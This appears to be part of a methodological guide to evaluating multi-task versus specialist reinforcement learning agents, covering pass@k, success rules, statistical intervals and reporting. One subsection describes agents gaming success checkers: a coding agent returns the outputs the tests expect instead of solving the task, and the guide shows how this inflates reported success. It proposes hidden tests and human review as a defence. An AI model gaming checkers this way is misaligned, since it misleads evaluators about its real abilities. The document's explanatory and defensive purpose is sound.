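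Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that the answer depends on the base model. In experiments with three small models, those that could do every step reliably sometimes failed to improve because they never produced a complete solution during training. With a modest number of worked examples, they succeeded often enough for reinforcement learning to improve them. This fits the GRPO formula, which gives no learning signal when every attempt in a group fails. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) makes the same criticism of standard training and argues that a curriculum can overcome the limit.

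When comparing agents, stating the number of attempts is safer than claiming a new ability. For example, other people can check the claim that "the trained agent solved 33 problems that its starting model failed in 256 attempts." Plotting pass@$k$ for the base model, the specialists and the multi-environment agent would also show whether joint training preserves more variety than specialist training.

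### Success checkers that an agent can game

A checker can pass an attempt that didn't complete the task. For instance, a coding agent might return the outputs that the tests check for without solving the general problem. If this earns the reward, training makes it more common.

The inflation is usually greatest in the training environments, because the agent has practised against those checkers thousands of times. A trick that depends on one environment's tests will rarely work in another. Let $s$ be the true success rate and $g$ the share of failed attempts that the checker wrongly passes. The reported success rate is then $s + (1-s)g$. In this invented example, the agent has learned to fool the checker in its training environments:

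| Agent and environments | True success | Failures wrongly passed | Reported success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, training environments | 30% | 2% | 31% |
| Trained agent, training environments | 60% | 50% | 80% |
| Trained agent, held-out environments | 40% | 2% | 41% |

The trained agent's gain over the base model appears to be 49 points instead of 30, and its generalisation gap appears to be 39 points instead of 20. An evaluator could wrongly conclude that the agent has excellent skills that don't transfer, when many of its successes on the training tasks weren't real.

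Gaming the checker can also distort the comparison with specialists. A specialist with more practice in one environment has more chances to find a flaw in its checker. A multi-environment agent may learn a trick that works in every environment with the same checker, and if the held-out environments use that checker too, the agent's scores there will also be inflated.

*To Mix or To Merge* describes automatically verifiable rewards as eliminating reward hacking, but this holds only if every solution the checker accepts is real. Many mathematics checkers test only the final answer. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems their models had solved. On one set of school-level problems, the trained model had at least one valid solution for 23 of 25, and the base model for 24 of 25. On AIME, the figures were 4 of 6 and 5 of 6, respectively. For the remaining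 problems, the models reached correct answers only through invalid reasoning. Those answers could be lucky guesses rather than learned tricks, but a checker that tests only the final answer would reward both.

A weak checker's errors matter more when $k$ is large. If the checker passes 2% of wrong attempts, an agent that can't solve a problem has a 73% chance of getting credit for it within 64 attempts. A claim that training added new abilities therefore requires a closer look at the attempts. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* does this by separating valid shortcuts from invalid steps that happened to earn the reward.

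The best protection is to add a second checker that no agent trained against, such as a hidden set of tests, and to have a person read a random sample of the successes. The evaluator should apply the original and second checkers to the same episodes from the base model, the specialists and the multi-environment agent. If the specialist's score falls from 80% to 60% under the second checker and the multi-environment agent's falls from 75% to 70%, the specialist's original lead came from successes that the second checker rejects.

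## Work one comparison through and report it

Suppose an evaluator has to decide whether a robot should learn four tasks, A to D, with one shared policy or with a specialist for each. All the figures in this example are invented. The multi-task agent, M, practises each task for 1 million steps, 4 million in total. One set of specialists, S1, gets 1 million steps each, and another set, S4, gets 4 million each. Every agent starts from the same base policy, with the same network size and the same tuning effort. Their success rates are:

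| Success counted | Agent | A | B | C | D | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the end | M | 90% | 75% | 55% | 40% | 65% |
| At the end | S1 | 80% | 60% | 50% | 10% | 50% |
| At the end | S4 | 95% | 90% | 85% | 10% | 70% |
| At any time | M | 95% | 80% | 60% | 45% | 70% |
| At any time | S1 | 100% | 90% | 90% | 20% | 75% |
| At any time | S4 | 100% | 100% | 95% | 25% | 80% |

### The training tasks

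M and the S1 specialists had the same amount of training on each task, so the difference between them estimates the effect of sharing one policy. If success is measured at the end of the episode, M leads on all four tasks and by 15 points on average. If success at any point in the episode counts, S1 leads on three of the four tasks and by 5 points on average.

The result reverses because many of the specialists' successes don't last. M reaches the goal and then loses it in 5% of episodes, and S1 does so in 25%. That 20-point difference turns M's 5-point deficit into a 15-point lead. If the robot has to leave things as it put them, that lead is the main result. The any-time rates show that the specialists usually reach the goal on tasks A to C, so changing how their training episodes end might teach them to stay there without any multi-task training.

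The household benchmark of Shukla and colleagues contains a reversal of this kind. For one object, a reinforcement learning policy trained on all the objects beat an imitation-trained policy by 79.0% to 72.6% when success counted at any time in the episode, but trailed it by 60.8% to 70.6% when success counted only at the end. The shared reinforcement learning policy trailed that object's specialist by 3 percentage points on the first measure and 12 on the second, so it lost more of its successes before the end than the specialist did.

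#### Four times the practice

S4 succeeds at the end of 70% of episodes, 5 percentage points more than M. Each S4 specialist trains on its one task for 4 million steps, as many as M has for all four tasks. A user who needs only task A, B or C should therefore spend all the steps on that task.

However, the four S4 specialists used 16 million steps in total. The data don't include a multi-task agent trained for 16 million steps, so they can't show which approach is better for someone who needs all four skills and can run that many steps.

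The extra practice raised the specialists' final success rate by 15 points on A, 30 on B and 35 on C, but left it at 10% on D, where M reaches 40%. Only M finishes above 30% on every training task, which matters if the robot has to do all four. This result also depends on the threshold. At 80%, S4 passes on three tasks and M on one.

A user with room for four networks could use S4 specialists for A, B and C, and M for D. The average would be 77.5%, and training would take 16 million steps, the same as for all four S4 specialists. The evaluator would need to confirm the 77.5% on new episodes, because picking the best agent for each task from the same test scores favours lucky results.

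#### How much of this could be chance?

M's lead on task D is only convincing with enough test episodes. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026), which generates robot policies automatically and scores them over ten trials, uses the Wilson interval. If an agent succeeds in a share $\hat{p}$ of $n$ episodes, the limits are

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

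with $z = 1.96$ for a 95% interval. With 10 episodes, one success gives an interval of 2% to 40%, and four successes give 17% to 69%. M's lead on task D could then easily be luck. With 100 episodes and the same success rates, the intervals are 6% to 17% and 31% to 50%, which is just enough to put M above 30%.

Those intervals apply to the agents that the evaluator trained, and another training run could give different agents. If the average score varies between runs with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the usual formula for the number of runs needed on each side to detect a true difference $\Delta$ is

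$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

This gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. *What Broke & Why* gives 16 runs per side for a 5-point gain and 99 for a 2-point gain, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 5 points. If the standard deviation in this example were 10 points, detecting M's lead over S1 would take 7 runs per side, and detecting S4's lead over M would take 63, which is more than most evaluators could run.

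### The held-out tasks

The evaluator also tests the agents on two tasks that were in nobody's original training set, then trains a new specialist on each, starting from the base policy. The average success rates at the end are:

| Agent | Practice on each held-out task | Success | M's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| M | None | 30% | |
| S1 specialists | None | 10% | +20 points |
| Base policy | None | 25% | +5 points |
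| New specialists | 1 million steps | 60% | −30 points |

M's score looks strong beside the S1 specialists, only slightly better than the base policy, and weak beside the new specialists.

M scored 30% on the new tasks, while the S1 specialists scored 10%. Both started from the base policy, which scored 25%, so 15 points of M's 20-point lead come from the specialists' decline after training on other tasks. Training on four tasks seems to have protected skills that training on one task damaged. That is useful, but there is little sign that M learned much that helps with the new tasks. With 100 test episodes per task, the 95% margin of error on its 5-point gain over the base policy is about 9 points, so the true gain could be zero.

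More episodes would narrow that margin but wouldn't make up for testing on only two tasks.

The new specialists scored 30 points higher than M on the held-out tasks after 2 million steps of training on those tasks. M had not trained on them, so its lower score doesn't show that it would be slow to learn them.

### A conclusion that the data support

The evaluator could write two opposite summaries of this experiment without getting a single number wrong. In the first, multi-task training raises success from 50% to 65% on the training tasks and from 10% to 30% on new ones. In the second, specialists beat the multi-task agent by 70% to 65% on the training tasks and by 60% to 30% on new ones. A fairer version would be:

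After 1 million training steps per task, the multi-task agent succeeded at the end of 65% of episodes, compared with 50% for specialists with the same practice. The specialists reached the goal at some point in more episodes (75% against 70%) but more often failed to stay there until the end. Specialists with four times the practice per task scored 70% at the end. Only the multi-task agent exceeded 30% on every training task. On two held-out tasks, it scored 30% without practice, which was close to the base policy's 25%. Specialists trained on those tasks scored twice as high as the multi-task agent.

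This supports choosing M if the robot needs all four skills and only 4 million training steps are available. It doesn't support a general claim that M "generalises to new tasks".

A report can be useful even when the data don't support naming a winner. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2024) compared two imitation-trained policies that had to put an energy bar on a tray. One succeeded in 13 of 20 trials and the other in 14, so the paper declined to name a better policy. The first usually failed because it couldn't grasp the bar or dropped it, while the second picked it up every time but sometimes failed to put it on the tray. The two policies therefore need different improvements, which the success rates alone would not reveal.

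### What to report

A comparison needs to state the unit in which it measures training budgets. *Learning What vs. Learning How* (2026) trains language-model agents to work through either one software interface or several. The single-interface agents go through the training tasks three times and the multi-interface agents once, which equalises the total number of attempts. Each single-interface agent therefore gets more practice on its own interface than the multi-interface agents do, just as the S4 specialists get more practice on their own tasks.

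A single untuned setting can change how methods rank. In *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, tightening the limit on how far each update can change the policy raised three methods' rewards on one task from 25–34 to about 81, putting them ahead of a method that had been beating them. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends reporting the tuning budget, for instance as the number of validation runs for each method.

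The success rule has to state when success is counted and how long an episode lasts, even on a familiar benchmark. *Chunking the Critic* (2025) counts success on Meta-World only at the last step, while the original rule counts it at any point in the episode. *Efficient Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with Cross-Task Policy Guidance* (2025) extended Meta-World's episodes from 150 to 200 steps, and a hand-written policy's success rate on the disassembly task rose from 50% to 91%.

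Reports should also specify whether they rank agents by success rate or return. In *Benchmarking Massively Parallelized Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Robotics Tasks*, a method without a critic had a higher success rate on ten tasks (95% interval: 88% to 94%) than the standard method (87% to 88%), but its average return was clearly lower, at 916 against 1,033.

According to the survey *Towards a Unified Understanding of Robot Manipulation* (2025), single-task studies frequently report the best checkpoint or an average of several good ones, while multi-task studies often report the last. This choice can change which method scores higher. In *BiGym 2.0*, Zhang and colleagues compared DEAS with Diffusion Policy at closing a dishwasher, a task on which DEAS got much worse late in training. DEAS was 37 points ahead at the methods' best checkpoints but 24 points behind over the last five.

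A comparison needs an interval for each task as well as for the average. In *Maco-RL*, Zhang and colleagues improved a language model's overall score on five benchmarks by 5.2 points, with a 95% interval of 2.7 to 7.7. But on four of the five benchmarks, the interval for the gain included zero. The data support an overall improvement but don't show that the model improved on every benchmark.

A report should also explain what variation its intervals cover. *Mulligan* (2026), a study of robot learning, explains that its simulation intervals cover differences between five training runs, while its real-robot intervals cover only differences between test episodes, because each real-robot policy comes from one run. Even when an interval covers differences between training runs, it can be misleadingly narrow if there are very few runs. In *CRAX*, the intervals on two tasks were narrower with three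 seeds than with 20, because the first three runs happened to have similar results.

The evaluator in the invented example should report all of the following:

| Item | What to state | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Budgets | Steps per task, total steps and updates for each agent | Readers can't tell whether the specialists had equal practice or four times as much. |
| Sizes | Parameters of each agent and of each full set of specialists | The effect of a larger network can look like a benefit of sharing. |
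| Tuning | Settings tried for each agent, and how the evaluator chose among them | A neglected baseline makes its rival look better than it is. |
| Success rule | The condition, when it must hold and the episode length | M's 15-point lead could be a 5-point deficit under another rule. |
| Checkpoint rule | Which checkpoints count, and which episodes the evaluator used to choose them | One side's luckiest checkpoint may compete with the other's typical one. |
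| Per-task scores | Every agent's score on every task | S4's higher average hides its failure on task D. |
| Comparators | What each agent practised, and the base policy's score | M's 30% on held-out tasks can pass for a large gain over its starting point. |
| Intervals | Numbers of seeds, tasks and episodes, and which of them the intervals cover | Readers may mistake noise for a difference between methods. |
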